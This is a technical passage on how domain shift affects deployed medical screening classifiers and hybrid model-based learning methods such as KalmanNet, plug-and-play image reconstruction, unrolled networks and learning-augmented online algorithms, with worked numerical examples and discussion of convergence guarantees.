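*AI Mammogram Diagnosis Under Real-World Conditions* summarises two breast-screening studies in which Google's system detected more cancers than the first human reader, with statistically equivalent specificity.

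The Indian result is good evidence that the deployed system worked, but weaker evidence that it tolerates domain shift. The system's training data included images from three Indian sources, so the patients and cameras may have been fairly familiar. Brant and colleagues, several of whom work for Google, also left out images on which the three graders could not agree, and these were probably among the hardest. As in Thailand, the system rejected many images. It rejected 20.9%, while the ophthalmologists found only 13.1% impossible to grade. Its rejection rate for patients over 60 was 32.5%.

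### Causes that change together

Good results from one screening system do not show that another would do as well. Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, invited five companies to have their systems tested on patients in northern India. One declined, and a system with US regulatory approval dropped out after an interim analysis showed low specificity. The other three graded photographs of 500 eyes, with sensitivities from 60% to 98% and specificities from 14% to 96%. The system with the lowest specificity reported retinopathy in 446 eyes, while the human grader found it in 133.

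The most accurate of the three systems had a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 96%. Its maker spent four months modifying it before Duggal and colleagues installed it at a health centre in Punjab, where 343 patients used it. It detected 78.9% of the cases there that needed a referral, with a specificity of 98.1%. The study also reports a sensitivity of 99.6% for retinopathy of any stage, but this is hard to reconcile with its counts. The system found retinopathy in 124 eyes and the human graders found it in 189, which would limit sensitivity to about 66%.

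These figures do not show how much the modifications helped, because the software, the site, the patients, the photographers and the definition of a case all changed between the two phases. The photographers alone may have made a large difference. Agreement between the system and the graders on image quality, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0 in February to 0.74 in June. Duggal and colleagues attribute this to the optometrist taking better photographs with experience.

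This system rejected too few images, the opposite fault to Google's. It graded 99.5% of the eyes, although the human graders judged 50 of them ungradable, including 21 with cataracts. Even a correct referral did not ensure treatment. Of 64 patients the clinic referred, the researchers could confirm that only nine followed the advice, and the most common reason for not going was the harvest.

Both these records and the ImageNet re-tests show that held-out accuracy can greatly overstate accuracy elsewhere, but the losses in these records are less regular. Every classifier lost a similar amount of accuracy on ImageNetV2, so the ranking stayed the same. Between sites, losses ranged from almost nothing for some retinopathy systems to 23 points for the tissue classifier, and in the earlier tests of tissue classifiers, equally accurate models could differ by 45 points at a new hospital.

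Retinal photographs may be an easier case, since they always show the same organ from the same angle and a quality filter removes many of the unusual ones. Selective publication may also contribute to the good results, because companies have little reason to publish bad ones. Brant and colleagues believe their report was the first large one on how an approved eye-screening system performed after its release. They also warn that software updates can accidentally make a system worse, so good results apply only to the version that produced them.

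## How a neural estimator is placed inside a classical algorithm

The classifiers in hospitals and clinics learned the whole path from image to diagnosis, so a change at a new site could affect any step. In a hybrid, where domain shift can enter depends on which part is learned.

### A taxonomy of hybrids

The 2020 article *Model-Based Deep Learning*, by Nir Shlezinger, Yonina Eldar and two co-authors, sorts hybrids into two groups. In "DNN-aided inference" (DNN stands for deep neural network), a classical algorithm produces the answer and a network supplies part of the computation. In "model-aided networks", a network produces the answer, but its layers imitate the steps of a classical algorithm. Shlezinger and Eldar's 2023 monograph, also called *Model-Based Deep Learning*, adds learned optimisation, which leaves the algorithm unchanged and uses training only to set the few numbers an engineer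 would otherwise tune by hand. The monograph places all of these on a spectrum from task-specific algorithms with few parameters to networks with very many parameters that suit almost any task.

It recommends hybrids when engineers know only some of the equations, and also when they know all of them but can't solve them efficiently. Compared with a classical algorithm, a hybrid can tolerate errors in the equations and often runs faster. Compared with an end-to-end network, it should need less training data and generalise better, and its intermediate quantities have a known meaning. *Model-Based Machine Learning for Communications* (2021) explains that a single intermediate quantity is much simpler to learn than the whole task, so a small network and a small training set can be enough. These arguments come from people who design hybrids, and experiments are needed to show whether hybrids generalise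 better under domain shift.

The monograph also recommends that the designer choose the algorithm according to what is known about the problem and use learning to fill in what is unknown. In tracking, for example, the designer usually knows the laws of motion at least roughly, but not the size of the random errors.

### The Kalman filter

A Kalman filter estimates a changing quantity, called the state, from noisy readings. For a state x and a reading y at time t, it assumes

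xₜ = f(xₜ₋₁) + wₜ

yₜ = h(xₜ) + vₜ

Here f is the equation of motion and h gives the reading a perfect sensor would produce. The random errors w and v have variances Q and R. Q is large when the motion is erratic, and R is large when the sensor is noisy.

Suppose that the state is a position on a line and the sensor measures it directly, so h(x) = x. The filter then predicts and corrects like the earlier car tracker, and calculates from the variances how far to trust each reading:

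1. Along with the prediction, it computes the variance P of the prediction's error, which is the variance left over from the previous step, carried through the motion, plus Q.
2. It corrects the prediction by a fraction K of the innovation, the difference between the reading and the prediction. This fraction, the Kalman gain, is K = P / (P + R), and the error variance of the new estimate is (1 − K)P.

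For example, let the prediction be 10 with variance 4, and the reading 13 with noise variance 1. The gain is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, so the estimate is 10 + 0.8 × 3 = 12.4, with an error variance of 0.8. If the noise variance is really 16, the right gain is 4/(4 + 16) = 0.2 and the estimate should be 10.6.

A filter still set to a noise variance of 1 keeps using a gain of 0.8. For any gain K, the true error variance is (1 − K)²P + K²R, which here is 0.16 + 10.24 = 10.4. This is worse than the 4 it would get by ignoring the sensor, and the right gain would give 3.2. However, the filter calculates its error variance as 0.8.

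With several quantities to track, such as position and speed, the variances become matrices and so does the gain:

K = P Hᵀ (H P Hᵀ + R)⁻¹

where the matrix H describes how the readings depend on the state, and Hᵀ is its transpose. A reading of position can then also correct the estimate of speed. If f and h are linear and the noise follows a bell curve with known variances, no other method has a smaller mean squared error. When f or h is curved, the extended Kalman filter replaces each curve with a straight line through the current estimate, which works well if the curve is gentle.

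Engineers can often derive f and h from physics, but they usually set Q and R by trial and error. Learned optimisation sets Q and R by training instead and leaves the rest of the filter unchanged. Every step of the filter is differentiable, so a program can compute how a small change in Q or R would alter the final error, and adjust both to reduce it. In an example in *Model-Based Deep Learning*, 20 recorded trajectories were enough to bring a filter with a wrong Q close to the accuracy of one with the correct Q.

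### KalmanNet

*KalmanNet* (Revach, Shlezinger and colleagues, 2021) goes further and removes the noise variances from the filter. A recurrent neural network outputs the gain directly, while the prediction, the subtraction and the correction stay the same. The network carries a memory from one time step to the next, which it needs because the right gain depends on earlier steps. In the example above, the error variance falls from 4 to 0.8 after one good reading, so the next reading should usually get a smaller gain.

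The network's inputs are differences: the change in the reading since the last step, the innovation, the change between the last two estimates, and the last correction. Taking differences removes most of the predictable motion and leaves mainly the effects of noise, which the gain depends on.

This choice of inputs mattered a great deal. Revach and colleagues trained several networks on trajectories of 20 steps and tested them on trajectories of 200. One network used the known equation of motion but output a correction to the predicted state instead of a gain. With ordinary inputs, its mean squared error on the long trajectories was several hundred thousand times the optimum. With differences as inputs, its error was within 1% of the optimum, about as close as KalmanNet's. On this simple linear system, most of the ability to handle longer trajectories came from the inputs rather than the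 learned gain.

KalmanNet comes in two designs, one with a single large memory block and one with three smaller blocks. The three blocks stand for Q, P and the variance of the innovation, and are connected in the same order as the steps of the gain formula. However, training does not force the values in a block to equal the variance it stands for. In one experiment, the single-block design had about 500,000 parameters and the three-block design had about 25,000.

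Nobody has to tell the network what the right gain is. Training compares the final estimate with the true state, and the derivative of the squared error with respect to the gain is

2 × (K × innovation − (true state − prediction)) × innovation

If the true position in the example was 10.5, the derivative at a gain of 0.8 is 2 × (2.4 − 0.5) × 3 = 11.4. This is positive, so training lowers the gain. The training data must be recordings in which the true state is known. Engineers can obtain them by fitting extra sensors during field tests, or by working out the true path afterwards with a slower and more accurate method.

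### Wrong equations and changed conditions

KalmanNet can also compensate for errors in f and h. In a simulation of a chaotic system, Revach and colleagues rotated the sensor by one degree without changing the filter's equations. At the lowest noise level, the rotation multiplied the extended Kalman filter's mean squared error by about 150. KalmanNet's error was about four times that of a correctly aligned extended Kalman filter.

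But KalmanNet's training data came from the same misaligned sensor as its test data, so this result is not evidence of robustness to domain shift. The equations were wrong, but the distribution was the same in training and testing. If a technician later straightened the sensor, the equations would become correct, but the learned gain would face a domain shift.

A learned gain is in some ways harder to update than a classical one. An engineer who installs a new sensor with a noise variance of 16 can enter that value in an ordinary Kalman filter. KalmanNet has no parameter for it, because what the network learned about the old sensor is spread over its weights. Shlezinger and colleagues distinguish designs that learn missing parts of the equations from designs that, like KalmanNet, are trained to make the final estimate accurate. Their monograph compares the two approaches on a simple linear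 problem, and the results suggest a trade-off. Learning the missing parts worked better on noisy data when the remaining assumptions were right, while training for the final estimate worked better when they were slightly wrong.

KalmanNet still computes the innovation, the difference between a reading and its prediction, which is a useful warning sign because it doesn't require knowing the true state. In the scalar example, the innovation should have a variance of 4 + 1 = 5, so readings should typically differ from the prediction by about 2.2. If the noise variance rises from 1 to 16, the typical difference doubles to about 4.5.

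*Change-Aware Self-Adaptive AI-Aided Kalman Filters With Neural Change Point Detection* uses a second network to monitor the innovations and score how reliable the filter still is. When the score gets worse, the system retrains the gain network to make the innovations smaller, and it retrains more when the change seems larger. This retraining needs no true states from the new conditions. However, the monitoring network was trained on labelled trajectories with the same type of change as the test trajectories, so a new type of change could also be a domain shift for the monitor.

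The size of the innovations also doesn't show what has changed. A variance of 20 could mean that R has risen to 16, or that the vehicle now moves erratically and P has risen to 19. The right gain is 0.2 in the first case and 0.95 in the second. The pattern of innovations over time can help separate the two cases, but this takes more readings.

### Variants of KalmanNet

Later designs draw the line between training and equations in different places. Mehrfard, Duraisamy and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Learned State Estimation based on KalmanNet*, and Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Kalman Filtering for Unknown Dynamics*, describe many of them. From the least learned to the most:

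| Design | Learned from data | Fixed by equations |
|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter with trained noise variances | Q and R | Motion, sensor, gain formula, correction |
| Split-KalmanNet | Variances of the prediction and of the innovation | Motion, sensor, gain formula, correction |
| KalmanNet | Gain | Motion, sensor, correction |
| Latent-KalmanNet | Gain, and a conversion of complex readings into simple ones | Motion, correction |
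| Blind-KalmanNet | Gain and motion | Sensor, correction |

Domain shift can affect each additional learned part. If vehicles start to turn more sharply than in the training data, KalmanNet still predicts with the designer's equation of motion, and the shift may worsen only its gain. In Blind-KalmanNet, which Oh and colleagues propose for systems with an unknown equation of motion, the shift may also worsen the predictions.

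Other variants aim to adapt to different noise conditions. Adaptive-KalmanNet adds a network that adjusts the gain network according to a number describing the current noise. MAML-KalmanNet is pretrained on simulated data with many noise conditions, so that it can be adjusted with little real data. Recursive KalmanNet and Bayesian KalmanNet instead add an estimate of the error, which the original design lacks.

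Good results in simulation may not carry over to real sensors. Mehrfard and colleagues report that an earlier evaluation of the original KalmanNet on automotive radar data found it less accurate than a classical filter, with less stable tracking. Their own version has separate learned modules for radar, lidar and camera, and takes the type of road user and its motion as inputs. It narrowed the gap to classical filters but did not close it.

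A hybrid can also keep the whole classical algorithm and add a learned correction to its intermediate results. The monograph describes such a system for reconstructing a whole trajectory after the event. The algorithm repeatedly moves its estimate in the direction given by the equations, and a network adds a correction to each move. The correction can compensate for inaccurate equations, but if nothing limits its size, a network on unfamiliar data can also override accurate ones.

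### Plug-and-play reconstruction

Scanners and microscopes often measure an image only indirectly. The usual model is

y = Ax + n

where x is the unknown image, written as a list of pixel values, y is the list of measurements and n is noise. The matrix A describes the instrument. In a CT scanner, for example, each measurement depends on the total density along one ray through the body. Many different images can fit the same measurements, so a reconstruction algorithm also needs prior knowledge of what images look like.

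Classical algorithms express this knowledge as a penalty φ(x), which is small for plausible images, and alternate between two steps. One step changes the image to fit the measurements better. The other takes the result z and finds the image x that minimises

½‖x − z‖² + φ(x)

so that x stays close to z but looks more plausible. This is the same task as removing noise from z. It is hard to write down a φ that describes real images, but much easier to train a network to remove noise. Plug-and-play methods, which date from a 2013 paper by Venkatakrishnan and colleagues, therefore replace this step with a denoiser D, today usually a trained network. As Xu, Li and Tang (2026), in *Domain Adaptation of Mismatched Proximal Denoiser for Plug-and-Play Image Reconstruction*, present the method, with the usual squared-error measure of fit, one iteration is

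zₖ₊₁ = xₖ − η Aᵀ(Axₖ − y)

xₖ₊₁ = D(zₖ₊₁)

The term in brackets is the difference between the measurements that the current image would produce and the real ones. Aᵀ, the transpose of A, distributes the difference over the pixels that contributed to it, and η is the step size.

For example, a scanner might measure only the sum of an image's two pixels and get 10. If the first guess is (2, 4) and η is 0.25, the guess has a sum of 6, which is 4 too low, so the step towards the data adds 0.25 × 4 = 1 to each pixel and gives (3, 5). If the denoiser learned from smooth images and moves each pixel halfway towards the average of the two, it returns (3.5, 4.5). In the next iteration, the step towards the data gives (4, 5) and the denoiser returns (4.25, 4.75). The values eventually settle at (5, 5), because the measurement fixes the sum at 10 and the denoiser divides it equally.

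Suppose that a new scanner counts the second pixel twice, so the same image (5, 5) gives a reading of 15. The engineer replaces A but keeps the same denoiser, and the iteration settles at (5, 5) again. An end-to-end network trained on the old scanner would have learned to give each pixel half of the reading, so it would output (7.5, 7.5). The denoiser can be reused because its training involved no scanner, only clean images to which a program added noise. According to *Roadmap on Deep Learning for Microscopy* (2023), a purely learned reconstruction method needs a vast set of measurements paired with correct images.

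This protection covers only changes the engineer knows about and enters in A. If the scanner drifts out of calibration unnoticed, A is wrong and the data step pulls the image towards the wrong answer.

The denoiser is exposed to a different shift, called prior mismatch, in which its training images differ in kind from the image it has to reconstruct. If the true image is (2, 8), with a sharp edge between the pixels, the old scanner still reads 10 and the algorithm still returns (5, 5). That answer fits the measurement perfectly, so the error cannot be detected from the measurement. More measurements reduce the problem because the result then depends less on the denoiser.

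A milder shift occurs even when the denoiser was trained on the same kind of image. Denoisers usually train on images with added random noise, but the errors in zₖ come from the reconstruction and can look different. Xu and colleagues therefore warn that a denoiser with a lower error on ordinary noise may not give better reconstructions. Whether the iterations converge also depends on the denoiser, and convergence proofs require it to meet certain conditions.

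A related method uses a generator, a trained network G that turns a short list of numbers u into an image. The algorithm searches for the u that minimises

½‖y − A G(u)‖² + λ‖u‖²

where λ sets how strongly to prefer typical images. Here too, a new scanner requires only a new A. But the answer is always an image that the generator can produce, so an unusual feature outside its range cannot appear in the reconstruction, however clearly the measurements show it.

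### Unrolled networks

Plug-and-play methods can take many iterations. Unrolling, also called unfolding, fixes a small number of iterations in advance, treats each as a layer of a network, and trains all the layers together. Monga, Li and Eldar (2019), in *Algorithm Unrolling*, trace the idea to Gregor and LeCun's 2010 work on fast sparse coding, which represents a signal with as few nonzero numbers as possible.

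The algorithm they unrolled, ISTA, recovers a signal that consists mostly of zeros. It repeats

xₖ₊₁ = T(xₖ + μAᵀ(y − Axₖ))

where μ is a step size and T moves every value towards zero by a threshold β, stopping at zero. With β = 1, a value of 3 becomes 2 and a value of 0.4 becomes 0. Multiplying out the bracket gives

xₖ₊₁ = T(W₁y + W₂xₖ), with W₁ = μAᵀ and W₂ = I − μAᵀA

where I is the identity matrix. This has the same form as a layer of a neural network, which multiplies its inputs by matrices of weights and then applies a simple nonlinear function. Gregor and LeCun's version, LISTA, starts from this formula but lets training choose W₁, W₂ and β.

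The monograph describes three degrees of unrolling. The first and most limited trains only the step sizes and similar settings, with different values for each iteration, so a network with four iterations and two settings per iteration has eight learned numbers. The second, used in LISTA, also trains the matrices. For a signal of 200 values and 150 measurements, W₁ has 30,000 entries and W₂ has 40,000, or several times as many if each layer has its own matrices. The third, used in DetNet, a network that recovers transmitted symbols from a radio signal, also inserts ordinary trainable layers into each iteration, so the network only loosely resembles the original algorithm.

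Unrolled networks therefore lie between hybrids and end-to-end networks. Their layout comes from an algorithm, but training adjusts the whole system to make the final output accurate, and usually requires measurements paired with correct answers. One of the monograph's examples used 1,000 pairs. In return, the trained network can need fewer iterations. In the two-pixel example, a step size of 0.25 halves the error in the sum at each iteration. Training on that scanner could raise the step size to 0.5, which removes the error in one iteration.

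Step sizes tuned for one scanner can fail on another. On the scanner that counts the second pixel twice, the guess (2, 4) gives 10 instead of 15. A step size of 0.5 changes the guess to (4.5, 9), which gives 22.5 and increases the error from 5 to 7.5. A step size of 0.25 would have reduced the error to 1.25. In a network that keeps A and learns the step sizes, an engineer can still replace A but may have to train the step sizes again. LISTA's learned matrices have absorbed A, so a new scanner requires retraining, as it would for an end-to-end network. DetNet is an exception among the heavily trained designs, since it takes the matrix that describes the radio channel as an input.

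Changes in the images or the noise can also affect an unrolled network, because its settings are fitted to its training examples. *Deep Unfolding* (2025) lists operation in changing environments as a direction for further research. Unrolling a plug-and-play method and training its denoiser inside the iterations makes the method faster, but according to the monograph, this typically requires more labelled data. The denoiser's training is also no longer independent of the scanner.

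### Switching between complete systems

Some hybrids keep both the network and the classical algorithm intact and choose between them. *Hybrid Neural/Traditional OFDM Receiver with Learnable Decider* (Obeed and Jian, 2025) does this for a radio receiver, which must recover transmitted bits from a signal distorted by reflections and noise. The neural receiver beat the classical one on channels like those in its training data but did worse on some others.

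A smaller network examines the pilot signals, the known signals in every transmission, and decides which receiver should process the rest. Its training data came from running both receivers on the same transmissions and recording which made fewer errors. The data also included examples from one unusual channel on which the neural receiver was expected to do badly. In simulations with 18 types of channel, most of them absent from the neural receiver's training data, the combination matched or beat the better of the two receivers when the channel type varied at random.

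The classical receiver uses no learned quantities, so it works as well as before whenever the switch selects it. But the switch is a trained network, and it could select the wrong receiver on a channel unlike any in its own training data.

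## What is proved about hybrids, and on what conditions

In the hybrid radio receiver, a network decides which of two complete receivers to use, and nothing limits the damage if it decides wrongly on an unfamiliar channel. For some problems, a designer can prove such a limit in advance. An unconditional limit holds under any domain shift in the network's inputs, but other limits depend on properties of the learned component or of the fixed equations, which a shift may remove.

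### Ski rental with a prediction

A skier does not know how many days the season will last. Renting skis costs 1 a day and buying them costs 100. With hindsight, the best choice is to rent every day if the season is shorter than 100 days, and otherwise to buy on the first day. A company that can either rent cloud servers or buy its own machines faces the same problem.

Without a prediction, the skier can rent for 99 days and buy on day 100. The worst case is a season of 100 days or more, when the skier pays 199 instead of 100. That ratio of 1.99 is the lowest that any rule without random choices can guarantee.

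Now suppose a network predicts the length of the season. *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024; full version of a 2018 conference paper) shows that a skier who trusts the prediction completely can pay far more than necessary. If the network predicts a short season, this skier never buys, and a 1,000-day season costs 1,000 instead of 100.

Their rule has a trust parameter λ between 0 and 1, where a smaller value means more trust. If the predicted season is at least 100 days long, the skier buys on day 100λ. Otherwise the skier buys on day 100/λ. With λ = 0.5, these are days 50 and 200:

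| Predicted season | Actual season | Cost with prediction | Cost without prediction | Best possible cost | Ratio with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 200 days | 149 | 199 | 100 | 1.49 |
| Long | 50 days | 149 | 50 | 50 | 2.98 |
| Short | 50 days | 50 | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| Short | 200 days | 299 | 199 | 100 | 2.99 |

The general limits follow from the same cases. Let b be the price of the skis. After a long prediction, the skier buys on day λb and pays about λb + b in total. If the season really is long, the best cost is b, so the ratio is about 1 + λ. The worst case is a season that ends on the day of the purchase. The best cost is then only λb, and the ratio is

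(λb + b) / λb = 1 + 1/λ

If the prediction is for a short season, the skier pays at most about b/λ + b. The best cost in that case is b, so the ratio is again 1 + 1/λ.

The ratio is at most 1 + λ when the prediction is correct, and at most 1 + 1/λ whatever the prediction. Setting λ to 0.1 gives limits of 1.1 and 11. *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (2020) proves that no deterministic rule can improve one limit without worsening the other.

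Kumar and colleagues also show that the guarantees improve if the skier draws the buying day from a suitable probability distribution. For λ = 0.5 and a price of 100, the average cost is then at most 1.27 times the best possible cost if the prediction is correct, and at most 2.61 times whatever the prediction. The 2018 version gave a worst-case limit that was slightly too low, about 2.58 for these values, and the full version corrects it.

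A similar trade-off exists when the network predicts a probability for every possible season length. *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality* (2026) measures the extra cost in money instead of as a ratio. It proves that if a rule's extra cost is of order √b when the predicted distribution is correct, its extra cost can reach order b log b when the distribution is wrong.

The proofs do not depend on how the network produced its prediction, so the guarantee still holds after a domain shift. If the network learned from cold winters and the winters then become warmer, its predictions may all be too long, but with λ = 0.5 the skier still never pays more than three times the best cost. The hybrid can still do worse than the classical algorithm it replaced. A skier who pays 149 in a 50-day season is within the bound, but would have paid only 50 under the rule without a prediction.

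### Small errors in the prediction

Most predictions are neither perfect nor absurd, so the skier also needs to know what a moderate error costs. Kumar and colleagues prove that the ratio is at most

1 + λ + error / ((1 − λ) × best cost)

where the error is the difference in days between the predicted and actual season. Suppose that λ is 0.5, the network predicts 120 days and the season lasts 90. The formula gives 2.17, and the actual ratio is 149/90, or 1.66. Benomar and Perchet (2025), in *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, tighten the limit for this example to 2.0.

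Protection against small errors can conflict with protection against large ones. *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) points out that when the network predicts a short season, the skier could buy on day 100 instead of day 200. Buying earlier costs nothing extra if the prediction is right, and it lowers the worst-case ratio from 2.99 to 1.99. But if the network predicts 99 days and the season lasts 100, a skier who buys on day 100 pays 199, while one who planned to wait until day 200 pays only 100. Benomar and Perchet analyse buying days between 100 and 200 and find that waiting longer makes the cost less sensitive to small errors but can raise the average cost.

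Other problems are much more sensitive to prediction errors. Benomar and Perchet call an algorithm brittle if an arbitrarily small error can raise its ratio to the worst-case limit. One of their examples is a search for an object on an infinitely long line, starting from a known point. Given a prediction of the object's position, a searcher following the best known rule walks at most about 3 times the direct distance if the prediction is correct and 9 times if it is not. Without a prediction, the best possible limit is also 9. The searcher turns round exactly at the predicted position. If the object lies one step further on, the searcher walks back, searches a long stretch on the other side, and returns, which raises the ratio from 3 to almost 9.

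A remedy is to walk a random distance past the predicted position. In one version, this raises the limit on the ratio for a correct prediction from 3 to an average of 3.2, but limits the average to 4.4 if the prediction is 1% too short. The limit of 9 still holds for any prediction.

Brittleness can sometimes be avoided without weakening an algorithm's guarantees. In one example, a trader sees a sequence of prices between 1 and 100 and must accept one, or receive 1 if none was acceptable. An algorithm on the optimal trade-off can guarantee a fifth of the highest price when the prediction of that price is correct, and a twentieth whatever the prediction. An early algorithm with these guarantees waits for a price of 20 whenever the predicted maximum is 20 or more. If the prediction is 20 and prices peak at 19.99, the trader receives only 1.

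In *Pareto-Optimality, Smoothness, and Stochasticity in Learning-Augmented One-Max-Search*, Benomar, Croissant and colleagues (2025) replace this rule with one in which the lowest acceptable price rises gradually with the prediction. For a predicted maximum of 20, the trader accepts the first price of at least 7.37, so a peak at 19.99 causes no harm. Both of the original limits still hold. But they also report an earlier proof that if the trader may sell a little at a time, every algorithm on the optimal trade-off is brittle, so tolerating small errors requires a worse limit elsewhere.

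Even a mild domain shift usually causes small errors in almost every prediction, so a brittle algorithm may have no useful guarantee beyond its worst-case bound.

### Confining a network to a safe interval

The ski-rental rule uses only whether the prediction is above or below 100 days. A network could also choose the buying day itself, if a program restricts the choice. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) shows that the worst-case ratio is at most r if and only if the buying day is between b/(r − 1) and b(r − 1), where b is the price. For r = 3 and b = 100, the network could choose any day from 50 to 200.

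*Guarantees by Construction for Learned Finite Volume Schemes on Steady Supersonic Flow* (Gueyffier, 2026) applies the same idea to a simulation of air moving faster than sound. The solver divides space into triangular cells and stores the average density, velocity and pressure in each. To improve accuracy, it also estimates the slope of each quantity, which is how steeply it changes across a cell. Near a shock wave, a steep slope can give a negative density at a cell's edge, which is physically impossible and can stop the computation. Solvers therefore multiply the slope by a factor φ between 0 and 1, called a limiter.

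For example, a cell might have an average density of 4, while the lowest and highest averages among the cell and its neighbours are 1 and 6. With the full slope, the density would be 9 at one edge and −1 at the other, each 5 away from the average. φ can be at most (6 − 4)/5 = 0.4 to keep the higher value at or below 6, and at most (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6 to keep the lower value at or above 1. The cell's ceiling is the smaller of these, 0.4.

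By the interval lemma, every φ from 0 to the ceiling keeps all the edge values between the lowest and highest average, because a smaller φ only moves each edge value closer to the cell's own average. The network outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the program multiplies it by the ceiling. If the network outputs 0.5, φ is 0.2 and the edge densities are 5 and 3. No output can move them outside the range from 2 to 6.

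The network also adjusts each neighbour's weight in the slope estimate. A formula limits each adjustment to between −50% and +50%, so the network can never remove a neighbour from the estimate or reverse its effect, and the equations for the slope always have a solution.

Earlier learned solvers used a penalty during training to discourage impossible values. Gueyffier objects that penalties only act on situations in the training data. A shift can take the solver into other situations, but the ceiling still applies there because the program enforces it in every cell at every step.

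The lemma alone does not guarantee that the simulation stays physically possible, because it covers only edge values within one time step. The solver uses those values to compute new cell averages, which must also be positive. Further corrections shrink the slopes where necessary, and the time step must be short enough. The standard formula for a safe time step was proved for a simpler solver that computes the flow between cells differently. Gueyffier extends the argument to the new solver, provided that a certain ratio stays below 1.

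The evidence for that condition is a single simulation of 15,233 steps, in which the ratio peaked at 0.242. This leaves a wide margin, but a different flow could have a higher ratio. Gueyffier also notes that the condition is weaker than the conclusion it is meant to support. In a further check, the largest safe time step at every point examined was at least fourteen times the one used.

The guarantee applies only to one particular combination of network, formula for the flow between cells, treatment of walls and time step. When Gueyffier replaced only the flow formula, one cell reached an impossible state after about 2,000 steps. The limiter was at zero in that cell, so the network was not the cause.

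The solver has an optional setting, K, that lets edge values go slightly beyond the neighbouring averages. The paper gives K as 0 in one place and 0.5 in another, so it is unclear whether the reported simulations used the strict form of the lemma, although no negative densities or pressures occurred with any of the four values of K tested. The proof that the solver is stable also doesn't cover the learned slopes. A simulation can keep every density and pressure positive until the last step and still become unstable, so Gueyffier tests stability with a short simulation after every change to the software.

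### When plug-and-play methods converge

The theorems on whether plug-and-play methods settle down, as they alternate between fitting the measurements and denoising, place conditions on the denoiser.

One standard condition concerns the residual, R(x) = x − D(x), which is what the denoiser D removes from an image x. For any two images u and v, it requires

‖R(u) − R(v)‖ ≤ L ‖u − v‖, with L < 1

In words, the difference between what the denoiser removes from two images must be smaller than the difference between the images. In *A New Convergence Analysis of Plug-and-Play Proximal Gradient Descent Under Prior Mismatch*, Xu, Li and Tang (2026) trace this condition to 2019 work by Ryu and co-authors. They note that it is less strict than requiring the denoiser itself to bring images closer together.

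The earlier two-pixel denoiser, which moves each pixel halfway towards the average, satisfies the condition with L = 0.5. A denoiser that rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 10 violates it. It turns 4.9 into 0 and 5.1 into 10, so two inputs that differ by only 0.2 receive changes of −4.9 and +4.9.

If L is too large but known, an engineer can restore the condition by mixing the denoiser's output with its input. For L = 2, a mixture of 40% output and 60% input reduces L to 0.8, though each iteration then removes less noise. L is hard to determine for a large network. *Convergent Plug-and-Play Image Restoration with Annealed Noise Levels* (Hurault, 2026) describes a method that adds a term to the training objective to keep L below 1. This term has the same weakness as the penalties in learned flow solvers, because it acts on training images and the iterations may produce very different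 images after a shift.

### What they converge to

Hurault distinguishes two kinds of convergence result. Some theorems prove only that the iterations reach a fixed point, an image that another iteration would leave unchanged. Others prove that the iterations reduce the sum of the misfit to the measurements and a penalty determined by the denoiser, and that they approach a stationary point, an image where the slope of this sum is zero. That image may have the lowest sum of all images, the lowest only among similar images, or neither.

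The second kind of result also requires the residual to be the gradient of some function. Ordinary trained denoisers don't meet this condition in practice. Engineers can guarantee it by design if they train a network to output a single number and use the gradient of that number with respect to the network's input as the residual. The condition on L, by contrast, usually depends on training.

Until recently, most proofs also assumed the same denoiser throughout. Engineers often start with strong denoising to recover large structures, then reduce it to recover details. Hurault proves convergence to stationary points for several methods that do this, provided that the denoising strength never increases and approaches a level above zero.

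None of these theorems proves that the result is the true image. The two-pixel denoiser corresponds to a penalty of half the sum of the squared differences between each pixel and the average of the two. This penalty is 0 for (5, 5) and 9 for (2, 8), so the theory predicts the earlier convergence to (5, 5) even though the true image was (2, 8).

The result is also not necessarily the most probable image under the training distribution. Pesme, Meanti and colleagues (2025) explain in *MAP Estimation with Denoisers* that denoisers usually learn to minimise the mean squared error, so they output an average of the plausible clean images. The classical step that a denoiser replaces selects the single most probable one. Suppose a pixel is 0 in 60% of clean images and 10 in the other 40%, and its noisy value is 5. The average is 4, which occurs in no clean image, while the most probable value is 0.

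Pesme and colleagues prove that a different procedure does approach the correct result of the classical step. It repeatedly averages a denoised image with the original noisy one and reduces the denoising strength each time. After k repetitions, the remaining error is roughly proportional to 1/k. But the proof assumes that the logarithm of the image distribution is concave, which rules out distributions with several peaks, like that of the pixel above. Pesme and colleagues call this assumption idealised.

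### Convergence under prior mismatch

To analyse prior mismatch, Xu and colleagues compare the denoiser in use, trained on a different kind of image, with an ideal one for the target images. At iteration k, the mismatch error εₖ measures how much worse the actual denoiser's output is than the ideal one's, judged by the quantity that the ideal denoiser minimises. They prove that after t iterations

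average squared slope ≤ (C₁ + C₂(ε₁ + … + εₜ)) / t

where the slope is that of the overall objective with the ideal denoiser, C₁ depends on the starting image, and C₂ depends on the measurement model and the ideal denoiser. If all the mismatch errors together add up to a finite total, the right-hand side shrinks to zero. The iterations then approach a stationary point of the ideal objective, despite the mismatched denoiser.

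The mismatch errors have a finite total if, for example, they shrink in proportion to 1/k². This condition is demanding, because a denoiser trained on faces doesn't generally become better suited to landscapes as the iterations continue. If the mismatch error stays at a constant ε, the upper bound on the average squared slope falls toward C₂ε instead of zero. With the plausible values C₁ = 320 and C₂ = 40, a constant error of 0.01 gives a bound of 0.72 after 1,000 iterations and 0.40 after a million. The actual average may be smaller, but the theorem no longer guarantees convergence to the ideal objective's stationary points.

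An engineer also cannot check the condition directly, because measuring the mismatch error requires the ideal denoiser, which the engineer does not have. The theorem further assumes that both denoisers can produce exactly the same set of images. Xu and colleagues consider this assumption mild, but it seems less mild when one denoiser was trained on faces and the other on landscapes.

One way to reduce the mismatch without retraining is to apply the denoiser to rotated and flipped copies of the image, undo each rotation or flip, and average the results. If the ideal denoiser treats all orientations alike, this cancels the part of the error that depends on orientation. Errors that are the same in every orientation, such as a general tendency to blur fine texture, remain.

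### Fixed steps and error bounds

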